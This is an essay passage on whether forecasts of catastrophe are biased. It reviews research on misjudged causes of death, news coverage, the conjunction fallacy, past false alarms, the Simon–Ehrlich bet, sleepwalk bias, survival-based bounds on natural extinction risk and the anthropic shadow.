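
### Memorable causes of death

Availability can cause pessimism only if bad events are more memorable than good or neutral ones. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people heard a list of well-known men and women and then said which sex had more names on it. They thought the sex with the more famous names had more. They made this mistake because famous names are easier to recall, and fear played no part in it.

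In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans about 41 causes of death, some much more memorable than others. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared the causes in pairs. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought strokes killed more. The students also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many people.

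In another experiment, the researchers told people that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked how many died from each of the other causes. The table compares the typical answers of 39 participants with the true figures. The typical answer is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few huge guesses. The last column shows how many deaths from each cause the local newspaper reported over 184 days.

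| Cause | Deaths per year | Typical estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 111 |

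Lichtenstein and colleagues count tornadoes, floods, homicide and cancer among the overestimated causes of death, and diabetes, strokes and asthma among the underestimated ones. By "overestimated" they mean that people's estimates were high compared with a curve the researchers fitted to all the answers, not compared with the true number of deaths. People put homicide at less than half its true figure, but it still counts as overestimated because the curve gives an estimate of only about 4,000 deaths for a cause that common.

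The curve reflects a more general error. People overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from most of the more common ones. Costello and Watts's model of random memory errors implies a similar pattern even for causes nobody finds frightening. Participants also estimated that smallpox killed 88 Americans a year, though nobody in the country had died of it since 1949.

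Taken literally, the estimates are far too optimistic about total deaths. They imply that disease and accidents together would kill about 167,000 people a year in a population of 205 million, and at that rate Americans would live more than a thousand years on average. The participants obviously did not believe this, and probably anchored on the 50,000 road deaths. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, ranked the causes in almost the same order but gave lower figures for most of them, including 3,691 for homicide.

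The study is therefore better evidence of how people rank dangers by frequency than of whether they overestimate danger in general. Other experiments don't settle whether people overestimate danger in general either, since Lieder and colleagues' participants greatly overestimated how common murder is.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also asked people to compare the frequencies of English words and of occupations. People did best with words and worst with causes of death. One explanation is that people come across thousands of words every day but hear of few deaths, and the deaths they hear of are not a representative sample.

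### What newspapers report

The newspaper column in the table shows how unrepresentative the sample can be. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space. It never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes and breast cancer.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the Oregon newspaper with one from Massachusetts to see whether this was peculiar to one town. Slovic and colleagues report that the two had very similar biases. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long.

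Later comparisons found much the same. Public Health Post's *Death Watch* presents figures that Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, compiled from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* for 1999 to 2016. Both papers covered terrorism and homicide far more, and heart disease, cancer and diabetes far less, than their death tolls would suggest. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes a newer study in which terrorism and homicide again overshadowed chronic disease, which accounts for 70% of American deaths.

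Editors have good reasons not to cover causes of death in proportion to their frequency, since few readers would want long daily coverage of heart disease. They may also be responding to what readers choose. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different versions of its stories. The trials covered about 105,000 versions and recorded 5.7 million clicks. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

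The effect of one word is small. Readers clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a 2.3% increase would raise that to just under 1.6%. But an editor who tests many headlines and keeps the winners will slowly learn to prefer gloomy ones. Even so, Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so readers' taste for bad news had not made the headlines mostly negative. A click is also evidence only that a headline interested someone, not that the reader then thought the world more dangerous.

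### Whether estimates follow the news

Combs and Slovic found that people's estimates of how many deaths each cause produces closely matched newspaper coverage. With the true frequency of each cause held constant, the correlation between estimated deaths and deaths reported was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn against concluding that the newspapers caused the errors in people's estimates, because editors may equally have been following readers' opinions about what matters.

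More seriously, the match may not hold elsewhere. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for later studies that repeated the 1978 work and measured both estimates and media coverage. He found two, one of 45 people in Germany and one of 85 in Switzerland. He then sorted the causes of death into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, leaving out two he could not classify, and compared each cause's true rank with its rank in the media and in people's estimates.

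On a scale from 0 for the rarest cause to 1 for the most common, media coverage moved dramatic causes up by about 0.26 relative to undramatic ones across the three studies combined. People's estimates moved them up by only 0.03, which is compatible with no effect. Dramatic causes did stand out in the 1978 estimates, but not in the German or Swiss ones, and the combined evidence favoured "no difference" by about seven to one. Pachur also checked eight further sets of estimates that came without media data, and most showed no sign that people overestimate dramatic causes.

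Ranks can be right even when the numbers are far off, and Pachur accepts that they may miss finer distortions. His result also leaves open whether news makes people worry more about a danger, as opposed to thinking it more common. Still, it badly weakens the usual claim that people overestimate how common dangers are when the news covers them.

Even the original participants seem to have discounted much of what they read. Their newspaper reported almost ten homicides for every suicide, but the estimates in the table imply a ratio of only about 1.3, compared with a true ratio of about 0.8. They did much worse when they compared the two causes directly, with the students judging homicide about five times as common as suicide.

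In all three studies, people gave higher estimates for causes of death that had killed more of their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people notice where a memory comes from and trust cases they know personally more than cases from the media. This seems sensible, and he finds that personal cases were a somewhat better guide to the true ranking.

Memory is of little help in judging catastrophes that nobody has experienced. A person who looks for acquaintances who died in an engineered pandemic will find none, and might conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to prepare for losses no greater than those from the worst flood they remembered. Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after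 an earthquake and then fall as people forget it. If forecasters think like this, they will underestimate any disaster much larger than those they remember.

People may also rely on what others say about a danger. Slovic and colleagues suggest that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who worked on it drew public attention to a remote risk of contamination by new organisms. At first people praised them for being responsible. But as the speculation became more frightening, it received more publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. This example supports the sceptics better than the death estimates do, because the public had no cases of its own to count. However, it is only one episode, and nobody measured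 how probable people thought an accident was.

### The argument from crisis

Campaigners also supply bad news. People who want less crime or inequality often say that the problem has been getting worse and that we must therefore act. This "argument from crisis" is persuasive partly because people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. An audience may be calm about inequality that has not changed for decades, but alarmed to hear that society has "lost" the greater equality it had ten years ago.

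The trend shouldn't matter this much. If a policy would prevent a thousand burglaries, the households benefit just as much whether burglaries rose or fell last year. But a rise can matter if it is likely to continue, because the problem will then be bigger next year. And if burglaries were less common ten years ago, a lower rate is clearly possible, though the methods that worked then may not work now.

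Campaigners can give the public the wrong impression without lying. Suppose ten social problems are getting worse and ten are getting better. If the campaigners for the first ten mention the trend and the campaigners for the other ten don't, the public hears ten reports of decline and none of improvement. If half of the second group persuade themselves that their problem is growing, the public hears fifteen reports of decline. Each campaigner has only tried to help one cause, but anyone who listens to all of them will conclude that nearly everything is getting worse.

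Some people may also think the world is deteriorating because they want radical change, which a crisis would justify. We usually assume that the pessimism leads to the radical politics.

The idea is plausible, but there is no good evidence for it. Showing that a style of argument persuades people about one problem does not show that it makes them pessimistic in general. Researchers could check whether people are less gloomy in countries where the government stops campaigners from declaring emergencies, though censorship would affect much else as well. Some speakers, such as a company that sells a dangerous product or a minister who hopes to be re-elected, gain instead by saying that everything is under control.

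The argument from crisis is also about trends, not the probability that a forecast of catastrophe estimates. A campaigner against nuclear weapons could exaggerate how fast the danger is growing and still underestimate how large it is.

### Detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, show that a detailed story can seem more probable than a vaguer one. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The longer description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

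In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Students made the same kind of error. One group gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than a thousand people in North America, while another gave 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood.

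No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. But the two averages can't both be right, and the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The story about Poland may have led the second group to overestimate the danger. Or it may have reminded them of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't settle the question, because both groups thought them very unlikely.

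Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who studies expert forecasts, found a related problem in exercises where experts imagined various futures for a country. As they imagined more futures, the probabilities they gave rose until they added up to more than 100%. Unpacking has a similar effect, and it raises the probabilities of hopeful outcomes as well as bleak ones. At least some of the experts' probabilities must have been too high, but we can't identify which ones from the total alone.

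Several of Tversky and Kahneman's other examples do not involve disasters. One was about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Students ranked several possible results of his next race by probability, including a fast second half, a mile in under four minutes, and both together. Nearly half ranked both together as more probable than either alone. In another experiment, students chose which sequence of colours to bet on in a series of die rolls. About two-thirds chose a longer sequence over a shorter one that it contained, even when they could win real money. The longer sequence looked more typical of the die, but the shorter one had to appear whenever the longer one did.

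A causal link seems to be what makes many such stories convincing. In one problem, 58% of students mistakenly thought that a man picked at random from a survey was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made this mistake when the person over 55 was someone else in the survey. Readers who see that one event would explain another may confuse how coherent the story is with how likely it is.

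Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging probability by stories can make success seem more likely, because the steps of a successful plan make a better story than the many unlikely ways it could fail. Someone who judges this way will expect success even when failure is equally probable.

Whether stories make long-range forecasts too gloomy therefore depends on which futures people describe in detail. Writers on catastrophe describe disasters in detail, while engineers and investors do the same for the products they hope to build. The Istanbul experiment gives a reason to distrust a vivid nuclear war scenario with a named country, a date and a chain of blunders. Someone who hears it should ask how probable *any* nuclear war is before deciding how probable this one is. The same advice applies to a vivid account of how a new technology will end poverty.

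### Hopeful for oneself, gloomy about the country

If people were simply inclined to expect the worst, they should expect it for themselves too, but they mostly don't. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which the great majority of people thought they were better drivers than average, more likely than average to live past 80, and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. Some of these beliefs could be right. For example, most drivers could have fewer accidents than average if a few terrible drivers had most of the accidents, but that can hardly explain the whole pattern.

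People are often much gloomier about their country than about their own lives. Surveys in Britain found that the public thought crime was rising while fewer people were reporting that they had been victims. These answers are less inconsistent than they look, because most people are rarely or never victims. Their own experience is almost no evidence of whether crime is rising, so they have to base their opinion on something else.

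Slovic and colleagues explain the optimism about driving in a similar way. A bad driver speeds and tailgates on trip after trip without an accident and concludes that he is skilful. The news shows him accidents that happen to other people. He could reason sensibly from each source and end up thinking that the roads are dangerous but that he is safe.

People are also too optimistic about their plans, like the students who were 99% sure they would finish their projects by dates that fewer than half of them met. Professionals can make similar mistakes. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first full, yet engineers did not usually calculate the probability of failure. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho on engineers who were certain they had solved the many problems that arose during construction.

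Human extinction would happen both to society, which people tend to be gloomy about, and to the forecaster, who probably expects to live past 80. She may overestimate its probability if she thinks of it as a news story, and underestimate it if she thinks of it as her own death or as the failure of a project she works on. Studies of optimism and pessimism can't show which of these attitudes a particular forecaster has.

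### From ordinary estimates to long-range forecasts

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most were judging how common something already was. A forecaster of catastrophe has a different task. He may know the mortality figures and still have no record from which to estimate the chance of a nuclear war. The Istanbul forecasters are a closer comparison, because they were professionals answering questions about the future. They did no better than the students at avoiding the conjunction fallacy. But they answered from intuition, and we don't know whether a written analysis would have prevented this error.

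Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memory, imagination and publicity distort estimates of how many people die from each cause, explained the direction of the distortion, and asked them to avoid it. The students then judged which cause was deadlier in each of 31 pairs, most of which earlier participants had badly misjudged. They were right no more often than people who had received no warning.

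A warning of this kind leaves out how large the correction should be. In the Oregon newspaper, a homicide was about twelve times as likely to be reported as a suicide. A reader who knew that figure could divide the ratio of reported homicides to reported suicides by twelve and get the true ratio almost exactly, but a reader who knew only that newspapers exaggerate homicide would have to guess. A forecaster who suspects that films have made her too afraid of pandemics would also have to guess, because she has no better reason to halve her estimate than to divide it by ten. She would do better to leave the films aside and estimate the risk again from past outbreaks and from what laboratories can now do.

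A biased source can also lead to a true belief. Anyone who read the Oregon newspaper in 1975 would have concluded that homicide killed more Americans than tornadoes did, and they would have been right, since it killed about two hundred times as many. If we learned that the reader had never looked at a mortality table, we would have reason to trust the belief less, but not to believe the opposite.

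Testing the bias explanation properly would require forecasts as well as estimates of present frequencies. Researchers could collect old predictions of many kinds of disaster and record how much publicity each danger received at the time. If publicity misled the forecasters, the disasters that newspapers and films dwelt on should have happened less often than predicted, and the obscure ones at least as often as predicted. If both kinds happened less often than predicted, the forecasters were too pessimistic, but publicity was probably not the main reason.

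## The historical record of warnings and survivals

Two groups of researchers reviewed past warnings of disaster to see how many were false, and reached opposite conclusions. One group collected 26 alarms and judged them all wrong. The other examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as false.

### Two counts of false alarms

To predict how concern about global warming would turn out, Armstrong, Green and Soon looked for similar episodes in the past. Armstrong and Green study forecasting methods, and Soon is an astrophysicist. They searched the literature and asked experts to nominate cases. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) reports that this produced 71 nominations, of which 26 met three conditions: somebody had forecast a human catastrophe arising from people's effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and people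 had called for strong action. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) presented the count of 26 to a committee of the US Congress.

Armstrong and Green each scored a forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if it predicted something that had little or no effect, and −1 if it was wrong in direction. None of the 26 forecasts scored +1. Governments intervened in 23 cases, and the researchers judged that the intervention did harm in 20 and worked in none. They called these findings preliminary and expected them to change, but *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) gives the same totals.

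*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, starts from complaints that governments regulate too much. It is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, published in 2001, covered only hazards that governments had ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for cases that someone had called false alarms, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

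They counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Where they could, they relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Counting the verdicts in their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
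| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, official reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force. None is among Armstrong and colleagues' 26.

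### Why the counts disagree

The two groups considered many of the same dangers. Armstrong and colleagues' list of failed forecasts includes acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon gas in homes, mercury in fish, DDT and secondhand smoke. Hansen and Tickner classify all six as real risks.

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether a predicted catastrophe happened, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was a genuine hazard. The answers can differ, as they did for acid rain. An American research programme concluded in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitudes, but that most forests showed no known harm. Acid rain was therefore a genuine hazard, but predictions that forests in general would die were too pessimistic. So even though the 28 risks were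 real, the people who warned of them may have exaggerated.

The groups also placed the burden of proof differently. Hansen and Tickner don't count an alarm as false while the evidence remains unsettled. They class electromagnetic fields as unsettled, although the statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, understood the consensus to be that electrical wiring has no effect on cancer. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from four to twenty.

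A study of regulation can reasonably leave out the 11 alarms that regulators ignored, but a test of forecasters should include them. Health agencies went on recommending the measles vaccine despite a warning that linked it to autism, but that warning was still a false alarm, because large studies found no link. Counting all 11 as false, against the 28 real risks, would raise the share of false alarms from about one in eight to one in three. That is probably too high, because some of the 11, such as asbestos in hair dryers, may have been real hazards that regulators did not need to act on.

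Armstrong and colleagues' scoring leans the other way. Gelman, who had worked on radon, points out that they scored the forecast about radon in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. He understood it to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Their list also includes lead in petrol, asbestos, and a warning about soil erosion that they date to 1934, when dust storms were ruining farms on the Great Plains.

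Critics sometimes dispute the evidence for a warning. Green objects in The Gazette that officials assumed low doses of mercury cause harm similar to the known harm from high doses. If he is right, the warning went beyond the evidence, but that alone would not show it was false.

We should also be suspicious that none of the 26 forecasts was correct. If even one alarm in ten came true, a random sample of 26 would contain no correct forecasts only about 6% of the time. Either alarms of this kind come true very rarely, or the forecasts were selected and scored in a way that favoured failures.

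The selection of cases probably made warnings look wrong more often than they were, because the researchers asked experts to recall situations of "widespread alarm". People are more likely to remember a warning as an "alarm" if it proved wrong. Suppose there were 200 warnings, half of them correct, and the experts recalled 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Their list would contain 90 failures and 10 successes, so warnings would look wrong 90% of the time.

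Hansen and Tickner's list includes only warnings that someone had called false alarms, so it can show that critics often chose poor examples but not how often warnings are wrong. Their evidence also doesn't support their conclusion that false alarms are much rarer than neglected dangers, because the agency's editors had chosen the neglected dangers as instructive examples, not as a sample.

Most of these alarms were about limited harms. Gelman thinks it trivialises global warming to compare it with radon, though he is open to learning about large risks from smaller ones if researchers make the extrapolation explicit. Human extinction would require a much larger extrapolation.

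### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

A bet avoids some of these problems, because both sides fix the forecast and the test in advance. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 warning of famine is on Armstrong and colleagues' list, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

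The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58% of their value.

This was a clear win, but weak evidence about scarcity in general. Metal prices tend to move together because an industrial slump reduces demand for all of them, so five metals provide much less evidence than five independent tests would. Tin also fell because an international scheme that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985. The result depended heavily on the starting date. Later calculations show that Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods, including 2000 to 2010, when Chinese demand pushed metal prices up.

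Armstrong acknowledged a similar problem with his own bet. In 2007 he challenged former vice president Al Gore to a ten-year bet on global temperature, in which Armstrong would forecast no change. Gore declined. Armstrong thought he had only about a 70% chance of winning, even though he was almost certain he would win over a hundred years.

Simon's explanation for his optimism also complicates the test. He thought that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes. If so, a shortage may be averted partly because people react to the first signs of it. Even if Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, he could have been right about what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

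### Predictions, warnings and sleepwalking

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters often wrongly expect people to sleepwalk into a disaster, when people under pressure usually act with determination and ingenuity to prevent it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer fault.

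He suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse a prediction, which is what they would bet on, with a warning, which is what they think will happen unless somebody acts. If $A$ means that people take effective action and $D$ means that the disaster happens, then

$$P(D)=P(A)\,P(D\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(D\mid \text{not }A)$$

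Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 90% chance of failing if its owners do nothing and a 5% chance if they repair it. If she thinks they are 80% likely to repair it, she should predict a 22% chance of failure. She can warn of a 90% risk and predict a 22% risk without contradicting herself. But a critic who records only the 90% will think her far too pessimistic when the dam survives.

Her warning may also be why the owners act. If there was only a 30% chance that they would repair the dam before she spoke, the risk was then about 65%, and her warning lowered it to 22%. Schubert calls predictions that have this effect self-defeating. He adds that a frank warning may not prompt people to act, because they assume somebody will deal with the problem, so a person who wants action has a motive to predict disaster outright. A fire inspector who exaggerates has much the same motive.

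Schubert thinks sleepwalk bias gives us some reason to be less worried about existential risk, but he says people who study such risks may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also warns against relaxing, because an optimistic prediction can also defeat itself by persuading people to stop working on the problem.

His readers replied with examples of disasters that people failed to avert. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis that led to the First World War, but failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took reckless risks because they trusted the monetary authorities to prevent a collapse. The crew of the *Titanic* had more than two and a half hours to load the lifeboats, but did not fill them.

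Schubert answers that he never claimed people always avert disasters, only that forecasters expect failure more often than it occurs. He also points out that a disaster counts as the opposite error only if observers had expected somebody to prevent it. His readers say that 1914 and 2008 both meet this condition, because people expected the diplomats and the monetary authorities to cope. These cases are good evidence that the opposite error exists, but neither they nor Schubert's own examples can show which error is more common.

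Schubert later added to his essay a list of conditions that make sleepwalking likely, which is more useful than his general claim. People may fail to act if a disaster arrives too quickly, if they can't see it coming, or if voters care more about immediate problems. They may also fail if countries are in conflict or each hopes others will pay, or if the problem is technically harder than it looked. Schubert suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between disasters that meet these conditions and those that don't. If he is right, we should discount a warning about a slow and visible shortage more heavily than one about a fast-moving crisis between rival states.

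### Telling averted disasters from imaginary ones

Whether a quiet outcome counts against a warning depends on what people did about it.

| | Disaster follows | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People act | The danger was real, and the response was too weak or too late | Either the response averted the disaster or there was never any danger |
| People do not act | The warning was right | The danger was probably overstated |

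The absence of a disaster counts clearly against a warning only if no one acted on it. Governments acted on 23 of the 26 alarms that Armstrong and colleagues studied, so at most three can provide such evidence. A better place to look is among the alarms that Hansen and Tickner set aside because no regulator acted on them.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that a big one was due, and every new strain that scientists knew of had caused one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million. One official adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never properly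 discussed the idea.

Health officials stopped the swine flu vaccination programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. The vaccine can't explain why swine flu did not reappear that winter, since four-fifths of Americans were unvaccinated and the virus did not reappear in any other country either. The forecast was wrong, but the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable, as Hansen and Tickner suggest, because the influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and a precaution can be worth taking even if it usually proves unnecessary.

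With the ozone layer, by contrast, the damage began before governments acted. By 1985 scientists had measured a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. The danger was therefore real, though we can't infer from this loss how bad it would have become without the agreement.

A useful record of warnings would therefore include, along with each outcome, the author's estimates of the risk if nobody acted and of the risk after allowing for likely action. It would also include what people did and some measurable early sign of the disaster, such as the loss of ozone. Pinker counts Y2K as a failed prophecy, while Schubert counts it as a disaster that people may have prevented. Comparing organisations that repaired their software with similar ones that didn't would settle the matter better than noting that civilisation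 survived.

Researchers would also have to choose the warnings by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, for example by taking every warning that a national academy of sciences issued in a given decade. They should then look for disasters in the same period that nobody had predicted, because a sample of warnings can show how often warnings are false but not how often disasters happen without one.

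### Survival as evidence

None of these warnings bears directly on extinction. The closest thing to a record of extinction risk is how long humanity has survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this to estimate the maximum risk from natural causes.

They assume that the risk per year is roughly constant. If the rate is $\mu$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

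$$P(T\ge t)=e^{-\mu t}$$

where $T$ is the total lifetime of the species. If we choose a probability $L$ below which we would find survival too lucky to believe, the highest rate we can accept is

$$\mu=\frac{\ln(1/L)}{t}$$

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, they would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

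| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk giving a 10% chance of survival | Annual risk giving a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

(A 10% chance of surviving at some rate does not mean a 90% probability that the true rate is lower. That would also depend on how plausible each rate seemed beforehand.)

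This method has the advantage of not needing a list of dangers. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is evidence about every natural cause of extinction, including any that scientists have not discovered, so the method avoids the problem of omissions that the students and mechanics had with their fault trees.

It also partly answers a critic who asked Ord for an argument behind his estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural pandemics lead to existential catastrophe by 2100. The two-million-year record implies that the chance of extinction from all natural causes together is probably less than 1 in 8,700 per century. This limit does not cover catastrophes short of extinction, and it applies to pandemics only if they are no more dangerous to the species than they used to be. Modern travel may have made them more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease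 to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would need to have raised the risk at least 14-fold on their most cautious bound, or 870-fold on their most optimistic one.

They compared the bound with other evidence. The typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, more often than the bound would allow if each caused extinction. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, so most such eruptions probably don't threaten the whole species.

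The bound depends on 200,000 years of human survival, so it doesn't apply to new technologies such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years. The same formula with $t=80$ and a 10% chance of survival gives an annual risk of 2.9%, which would make extinction within a century about 94% likely. Surviving for 80 years is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Pinker's argument from the absence of past catastrophes is strong for asteroids but weak for engineered viruses.

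Snyder-Beattie and colleagues go further and conclude that the risk from human activity is probably greater than the risk from nature. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But this comparison relies on Kennedy's judgement and the invented one-in-a-thousand figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of this kind depend far more on speculation than estimates of natural risk do.

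### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the historical record can make a dangerous world look safe, because a species can study its past only if it has not gone extinct.

Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe has a probability $P$ of happening in some period, and kills everyone with probability $Q$ if it does. Among worlds that still have people in them, the proportion with such a catastrophe in their past is

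$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 90%, this comes to about 9%. Half of all worlds suffer the catastrophe, but only one in eleven surviving worlds has any trace of it. A survivor who relied on the record alone would conclude that such catastrophes are rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their bound. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step could happen at any time, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly such observers usually develop. The correction is small because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have produced them very early, and those scientists would find a short history behind them instead of the long one we find.

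The bound fails if the step always takes a fixed time. If no species could produce scientists in less than 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because chance plays a part in almost every biological and cultural process. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing could vary a good deal, though it doesn't show that science could have developed 100,000 years earlier.

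In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) makes the more basic objection that the existence of histories we could not observe does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk at all.

Taking our survival for granted can make a bias seem to arise when there is none. We can compare a dangerous world, where the chance of a catastrophe, $P$, is 50%, with a safe one, where it is 5%. In both, the chance that a catastrophe leaves no survivors, $Q$, is 90%. We look back and find no catastrophe. The chance that people are alive and find none is 50% in the dangerous world and 95% in the safe one, so our evidence favours the safe world by a factor of 1.9. If we instead take our survival for granted, the chances of finding none become 91% and 99.5%, which favours the safe world by a factor of only 1.09. The factor is smaller because survival is itself about 1.7 times as likely in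 the safe world, and taking it for granted discards that evidence.

The disagreement is therefore about whether our own survival counts as evidence when we could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that it does. A prisoner who survives the shots of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he has an excellent reason to believe that they meant to miss. Even someone who rejects this reasoning can accept the bound on natural extinction, because the correction hardly changes it unless scientists take a nearly fixed time to appear.

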